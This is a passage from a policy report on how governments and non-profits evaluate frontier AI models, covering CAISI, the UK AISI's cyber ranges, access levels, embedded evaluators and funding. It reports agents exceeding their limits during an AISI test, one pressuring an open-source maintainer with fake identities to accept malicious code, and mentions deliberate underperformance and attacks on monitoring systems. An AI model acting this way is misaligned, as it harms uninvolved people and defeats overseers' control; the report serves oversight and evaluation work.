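Embedded engineers could become too close to the companies they are testing. Taylor makes a similar criticism of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that AI companies would fund. Taylor argues that published methods and repeatable measurements would keep the work independent under his own scheme. These would help outsiders find errors in the published results, but not notice an alarming result that the engineers omit. CAISI would also need to commit in advance to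 publishing every result in the public tier.

The choice of subjects is cautious. Child safety and the tracing of AI-generated material matter, but neither is a dangerous capability like building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. Leaving hacking entirely to the classified tier would also mean publishing less than now, since CAISI already publishes hacking scores from public tests. CAISI could routinely publish a report on each major American model a month or two after its release, using the tests it ran on GLM-5.2. Attackers would learn little from another score on ExploitBench, and CAISI already has the software to run it.

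The delay would protect defenders' head start and reduce the risk of a dispute during a launch. It would only partly solve the problem of revealing the secret threshold. The government could reduce that risk further by changing the classified test more often, and giving away a rough idea of the threshold seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of regular public information about the most capable models.

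CAISI could do this without a new mission, because its remit, as NIST describes it, still includes assessing the capabilities of American systems. But it lacks secure permission to publish. Congress could require it to publish a report on each major model by a fixed date and let a named official remove sensitive passages, with a written reason for each removal. Without such a rule, a public tier would depend on the same officials who ordered the pause.

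### Depending on one government

A few officials stopped CAISI's reports without changing a law or publishing a decision. The centre was also in a weak position to resist. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST then took over as acting director. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, in the autumn, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office.

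Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to help the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and a centre with more influence inside government might be even less free to publish.

Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's role into law and increase its funding to $20 million. This would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But legal status alone wouldn't protect its reports, since in 2026 the administration left the centre in place but restricted what it could publish.

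CAISI's published results may all be accurate and still give a misleading picture because of how they are selected. The GLM-5.2 report shows no obvious sign of distortion, and in it CAISI credits the model with better resistance to hijacking than other open-weight models. But a reader who relied on CAISI's assessments would learn a lot about how far Chinese models trail American ones and much less about how dangerous the leading American models are. A government that wants its own companies to lead has an incentive to publish that selection, even if nobody intends to mislead.

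The public still had some independent information about American models, because other organisations were also testing them. Transformer reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. The public has no way to know whether CAISI found any that the companies did not mention.

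## What does the UK's AI Security Institute publish?

AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. It isn't a regulator. Developers decide for themselves whether to release a model that AISI has tested, as Buckley explains in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (2024), so AISI can influence a release only through persuasion. It has the fullest public record of any government evaluator.

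### Scores, trends and software

The earliest models named in AISI's list of publications are Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which AISI tested with its American counterpart in late 2024. In 2026 it published results for at least seven more, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and several Chinese models. Most of these reports are about hacking. As of late October, AISI had not published a similar report that year on how much a named model could help with biological or chemical weapons.

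For biology and chemistry, AISI mostly publishes trends across many models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it estimated that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024, and exceeded it by up to 60% by late 2025. It also estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. A government could use such trends to decide how quickly to strengthen its defences, but they are much less useful to a regulator with a question about one company's model.

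AISI is most open with its software. It released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, in spring 2024, and more than 50 people had contributed to it by that November. AISI then worked with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact to launch Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. Allaire explains in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been setting up the same tests separately, which duplicated work and meant that nobody outside checked for mistakes. The collection includes Cybench and several other agent tests that used to take a long time to set up. A researcher can now run any of them on a model with a single command.

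AISI has since released tools for isolating agents. In October 2026 it added Transect, which helps evaluators check their interpretation of a run against the transcript.

A university can therefore run many of the best-known public tests with the same software as AISI, but it can't run AISI's own hardest tests. Inspect Evals consists mainly of tests that other organisations had already designed and published. For its private hacking tasks and cyber ranges, AISI usually publishes the results and a description of the method, but not the tasks or full run records. It has also kept some results private for long periods, including those from its 2025 tests of open-weight models.

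### Access by agreement

AISI gets early access to closed models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* notes. It lost some of that access in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before.

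Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

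The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By 10 November, the institute was again testing an unreleased OpenAI model.

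After a closed model is released, AISI can test it as an ordinary customer, but the results would probably be less informative. Under its agreements with developers, AISI can have their misuse filters switched off. As a customer, it would have to test with the filters on, so a low score might show only that the filters had worked.

The agreements also make gaps in AISI's record hard to interpret. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, the developer may have declined a test, another government may have objected, or AISI may have tested the model and shared the results privately. AISI also needs the goodwill of the companies it reports on, which gives it a reason to soften its findings. There is no clear sign that it has done so, and it has published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and OpenAI.

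### A worked example: Kimi K3

Open-weight models avoid this problem once people can download them, and AISI and CAISI published an assessment of one, Kimi K3, even before then. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July.

They used two main tests. One is ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's public test of 41 browser flaws, which gives a model credit for each stage it reaches. The model first has to trigger the flaw and reproduce a crash. It then has to read and change memory that should be off limits, take control of what the program does next, and finally run code of its own choosing, which would let an attacker hijack the target.

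The other test is The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI uses regularly. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
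|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 38–57% in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report |
| Browser flaws taken to the final stage | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models, but how much worse depends on the measure. Judged by its ExploitBench score, Kimi K3 had more than half the ability of the best American model. But none of its 41 attempts reached the final stage, where an attacker gains full control.

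On the range, by contrast, the average understates the danger. Kimi K3 typically got about halfway, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Ten attempts also give a very rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%.

AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary and state several limits:

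- They ran only a selection of their hacking tests, because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.
- They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models.
- They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on.
- The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm.
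- The range's designers deliberately included a route for the attack.

The overall estimate combines results from different tests on one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solved half of a set of tasks would be expected to solve about 91% of them after gaining 400 points. The scale lets evaluators compare models given different tests. However, a reader has to trust that one number can summarise several kinds of hacking skill, although the estimate for Kimi K3 covered only one kind.

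The evaluators removed protections from the American models that an ordinary user would have had to get past, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores compare what the models can do, so they might understate how useful Kimi K3 was to an ordinary criminal compared with its American rivals.

ExploitBench soon stopped being useful for comparing the best models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. The test can still measure how close open-weight models are getting to that level.

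### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. It made the same comparison using the number of steps completed on The Last Ones.

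| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | None given, but below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline estimate holds for GLM-5.2 on both tests, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro only on the short tasks. On the cyber range, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best at hacking even then. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

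AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it estimated. The claim that the gap has narrowed is harder to check because AISI compared the new figures with its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, and readers have only its summary of those tests.

The estimate also measures only how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. The best closed models improved unusually quickly in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match that jump. Early evidence suggests they kept pace, since GLM-5.3 followed Mythos after five months.

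Price matters as well as ability. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, and could run them on private machines where no developer would notice.

### The range that was meant to last

After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built harder ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve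 Zero Energy* (2026).

The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

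GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Time and cost still distinguish the two models even though the success rate does not, so evaluators could get more use out of a saturated range by reporting time and cost too.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an alarm, and some Windows defences were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network's software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most companies' networks, it was also small and had no cloud services.

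AISI had also misconfigured the network's router, so the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had not planted a way into the range, but this accidental shortcut means the perfect scores are for an easier test than it intended. The models still had to work out attacks on hardened systems for themselves, and they built or repaired their own tools to do it, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

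Readers know about the shortcut only because AISI described it in a technical report. The score alone would have been more alarming and less accurate. But the results may also understate what the models can do, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

OpenAI had already given both models its own "Critical" rating for hacking ability, and AISI said its results supported that rating. This is a useful outside check on a developer's claim. The results couldn't yet be used to compare developers, because AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expected to test other companies' models later.

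### When agents acted outside the test

Tests like these can also harm people who aren't involved in them. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. Agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The incident led AISI to pause some of its testing.

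AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an evaluation of seven models in which 10 of the 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. Two of the actions came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine runs were all with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and made up about one in five of that model's 43 runs. That share isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions in general, partly because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

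In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they had not escaped from their isolated environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

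AISI committed to three changes before restarting the paused evaluations. By 1 October it had made all three, but more security work remained.

AISI staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default on these ranges, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. New real-time monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task. When designing evaluations, staff now also check that each task can be solved by the intended route and decide in advance how much damage a misbehaving agent could do.

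After the original report, AISI published a finding in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. It also planned an independent review by METR. Few organisations would disclose this much about their own mistakes, and these publications help other evaluators avoid the same one.

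OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own in 2026, and the American government responded with guidance in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices covering incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where developers test models.

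The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. They also define near-misses, so that organisations can learn from failures that almost happened.

Several of the practices address what went wrong at AISI. Operators should tell agents exactly what is in scope, restrict them to an approved list of internet addresses where possible, and use fresh machines for each run so that agents can't pass things to each other. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration errors, as the models later did with the router in Zero Energy. After an incident, they should tell the people affected and the government, and publish what they learned.

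All this makes realistic testing more expensive. AISI already had a security team and a large technical staff, and in August 2025 it had published *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, its own software for isolating agents. It still needed about two months and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to resume most of its work. An organisation that wanted to run similar tests would need people to watch the agents, a way to stop them quickly and a plan for contacting anyone they affected. If a cyber range were released to everyone, other evaluators wouldn't have to build their own, but they would still need these safeguards to run it safely.

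## Can non-profits do this work independently?

A non-profit evaluator has no shareholders, and no minister can order it to stop publishing. But it may rely on the companies it tests for unreleased models and free computing power, and its staff and donors may have ties to those companies. Its independence therefore depends on its funding and its agreements with developers as well as its legal form.

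Some third-party evaluators aren't non-profits. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would assess OpenAI's work. METR and Transluce are non-profits. Goodfire is a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

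### Who pays, and who controls the results

METR studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also took part in attacks on the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor agents internally. METR says each of these exercises lasted three weeks and exposed new weaknesses.

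Most of the funding for this work comes from donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but they give it a significant amount of free model use. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers.

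Companies used to have the right to approve certain METR reports before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR got better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a lot of confidential information, but could not veto the public report.

However, any company could withdraw from the pilot without the public knowing, and each could remove its own confidential information from the report. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It wanted to keep good relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the assessment.

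METR disclosed all this voluntarily and stands by its conclusions. Readers have good reason to take the published findings seriously, but they shouldn't infer much from what is missing, because outsiders wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined the pilot and left after an alarming result.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and built the FrontierMath test, takes money from AI developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit mainly on public research. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

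Most of Epoch AI's funding still comes from grants and donations. The donations it lists with amounts add up to about $50 million since 2022, and about $48 million of that (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. A donor that large could influence Epoch's work without a formal veto. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most, but it also benefits financially when the industry it measures does well.

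An organisation that only builds tests needs much less from developers. The Center for AI Safety could publish WMDP without any AI company's permission, and anyone could run it on an open-weight model. SecureBio and its partners decided for themselves which virology questions to restrict. But SecureBio also tests models, and it needs a developer's cooperation to test one before release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as one of the evaluators the company is working with.

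### How much access do evaluators need?

"Access" can mean anything from a few days of sending prompts to months inside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three dimensions. Model access is what evaluators can do with the model. Model information is what the company tells them about the model's training data, deployment, safeguards and internal test results. The third dimension is how much time they have to do the work.

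The researchers combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read the answers and the model's written reasoning, and use versions without refusals or filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, a summary of internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Find obvious weaknesses and provide basic assurance |
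| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on their own data, and see how likely it was to choose each word | Internal test methods, tool settings | At least 20 business days | Draw out hidden abilities, measure them more precisely and put safeguards under more pressure |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Look for behaviour that prompting misses, and check the company's own claims |

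In the accountancy example, evaluators with AL1 access could test a non-refusing version of the model on all forty practice servers. If the model did badly, they would have trouble telling whether it lacked the skill or was deliberately failing. With AL2 access, they could train it briefly on similar exercises and see whether its score rose sharply. With AL3 access, they could also search its internal calculations for signs of deliberate failure.

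AL2 also makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose that, on average, once in 200 attempts a model chooses the one-word command that would open a server. Evaluators who watched 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of never seeing it. If they could see the probability the model gave to each word, they could read off the 0.5%.

More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. Evaluators who have only a week can't read thousands of pages of internal reports, even if the company shares them all. Time has often been the tightest limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum the code requires and think companies could already offer AL2.

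As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model. That may be changing, because Goodfire's researchers are due to analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models under the November arrangement.

Companies worry that evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards. The concern is reasonable, since attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they got nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the company's own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging what they do.

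Without an agreement with the developer, an outsider can test a closed model after release as an ordinary customer. The filters stay on, as they would for AISI if it had no agreements. Usage limits may also prevent the outsider from making enough attempts for a reliable result. A high score still shows what any customer could get the model to do, but it comes too late to affect the release.

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain open-weight models, inspect their internal calculations and study them for as long as they like. This gives a university as much access to the model as AL3 would, though without the company's private information about how it trained the model. Non-profits can therefore test open-weight models most independently, and need the most help from developers to test unreleased closed models, which may be more capable.

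### Working inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The agreements that followed were more restrictive than these promises.

| Evaluator and company | Arrangement | Limits on publication |
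|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, without payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

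The details for METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Anthropic's announcement. Apollo and Transluce published their own terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models misbehave and whether its safeguards would catch them, rather than on dangerous capabilities. But similar restrictions would matter as much for a test of hacking or biological skills.

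Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

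The restriction on internal models is the most serious one for the public, because Transluce could find a problem with such a model that only OpenAI and its foundation's safety committee would hear about. However, Transluce can report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Apollo has similar rights.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

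The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside findings. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 separate findings in them, of which 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

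Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% probably overstates the share of findings that companies neglected, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the outside finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The study also combines government and academic reports with those of non-profits, so it can't show whether companies take non-profits less seriously.

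The other 25 findings are some evidence that public evaluations can lead to changes, though a private warning might have worked as well. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those in the drug, transport and finance industries. An evaluator could ask for a simple version in its agreement with a developer, requiring the developer to reply publicly to each serious finding within, say, 60 days and to let the evaluator repeat the test after any fix.

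Evaluators who get access may also produce very little evidence that a company can act on. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that major companies have promised access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Suppose six evaluators spend four months reading records of what a company's agents did, and report no serious concerns. Readers can't tell how reassuring this is unless they know how many records the evaluators read, how they chose them and whether they would have recognised a problem. To test whether they would, the company could let a third party hide twenty examples of sabotage among the records beforehand. If the evaluators found eighteen of these and no real cases, their report would be much stronger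 evidence than if they had found only three.

### Credibility without power

Gyges' *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence, has too few staff and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to remove it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic could end METR's access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) likewise points out that the whole field relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

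Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is more concerned with the field's structure. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organization. The charities and several evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has long worried about AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for these links. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an evaluator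 of oil companies with similar ties to the industry.

Evaluators have tried to set standards for themselves. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under its conditions, AI companies would not own or govern the evaluators inside them. The evaluators would have no other significant business with those companies, accept no payment that depended on their findings, and keep full editorial control.

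*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in AEF-1, the forum's more detailed standard. AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. The standard also can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

Non-profit evaluators have credibility but little power over the companies whose models they test, and this combination is more worrying than any one of these ties. A company can tell the public that respected outsiders tested its model, release the model whatever they found, and choose someone else next time. Evaluations may also shift the burden of proof onto the evaluator. If a company can go ahead unless an evaluator demonstrates a danger, a short or badly equipped test favours the company.

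METR replies, in part, that it never claimed this kind of power. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with companies as informal pilots and says that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that the 2026 pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It sees the pilot as a step towards a process that others could repeat with clearer rules on disclosure.

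On staff ties, Barnes argues that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR needs people who understand those details, and many such people could work for the companies instead. Barnes accepts that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. An evaluator can examine that material and tell the public its conclusions.

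These are good reasons for the work to continue, but anyone who gives them largely concedes that METR can't stop a company from doing anything. METR's caveats also reach only the people who read its reports, while a developer's launch announcement may reach millions. Evaluators could reduce the false reassurance by requiring any company that cites their results to state the terms of the test alongside them.

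The social ties do matter, and a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a company they have tested would help. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But METR has published weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence that its ties haven't stopped it from criticizing them. Dependence on access is the harder problem, because it would affect even an evaluator with no social ties to the industry.

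### What independence costs

The largest evaluators are now well funded. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from the same donor in October.

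Most gifts are far smaller. Epoch AI lists amounts for 18 donations. Their median is about $425,000, but the six over $1 million supplied 94% of the money. Smaller grants often pay for a particular project, such as piloting a new benchmark, while a few very large ones keep the organisation running.

Staff are a major expense because evaluators compete with AI companies for the same people. Barnes says the companies' rapidly rising pay makes recruitment partly a fundraising problem. A team of six working for four months, like Apollo's at OpenAI, does two person-years of work. Assuming each person costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the assessment would cost $1 million before computing and containment. METR could afford many assessments at that price, but a university group would probably need a special grant for one.

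The source of the money matters as well as the amount. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. If an evaluator's donor held $10 billion of shares in a developer, an evaluation that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the donor $100 million, more than METR raised in those six months. The donor might never interfere, but the evaluator's staff would know how much the donor could lose.

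Several arrangements would make this kind of pressure less effective:

- Donors disclose their stakes in AI companies and commit money for several years, so they can't respond to an unwelcome report by cancelling the next payment.
- No single donor provides more than perhaps a third of an evaluator's budget.
- Developers pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, instead of hiring their own.
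- Evaluators buy their own computing time for released models, so they can continue testing if a company withdraws its free credits.
- Agreements on unreleased models cover several releases, list the permitted grounds for redaction and don't let a company withdraw because of a finding.

Non-profits need staff, computing power and access to unreleased models. Access is probably the most valuable of these and the hardest for a non-profit to get. A non-profit with enough money can hire staff and buy computing power, but a company can still refuse to let anyone test its unreleased model.

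## Who should build which evaluation?

A company can deny a non-profit access to an unreleased model, but evaluators can build many tests without that access. Thurnherr and colleagues propose deciding who should build an evaluation by comparing what it requires with what each possible builder can offer. They describe four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Strengths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute builds the test | Secure, independent of AI companies, can use classified information | Takes a lot of public money and staff, and doesn't help other builders to develop |
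| A government institute builds it with contractors | Adds specialist skills, is fairly easy to oversee, can still use classified information | Expensive, and the partners have to coordinate |
| Third parties build it on grants | Helps new builders, lets several teams repeat each other's work, leaves room for experiments | Less quality control and less public accountability |
| Developers build it | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest, with less quality control and oversight |

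The grants could come from governments, foundations or AI companies. Developers could build tests voluntarily, or a law could require them to spend a fixed share of their budget or computing power on evaluation research.

### The criteria and how to apply them

The memo sets out eight criteria, although its abstract refers to nine. Four of them concern the danger. The builder needs expertise in the subject, such as virology, and may need security clearance if the test draws on classified information. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so. The builder should also have good reason to want an accurate result. If neither developers nor third parties do, a publicly accountable government body should play a bigger part.

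Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for security clearance. Much of the work on biological tests requires none, because a test can measure something as ordinary as how well a model explains a failed experiment. However, private organisations have difficulty working with classified material on a large scale, and can't use the most sensitive material at all.

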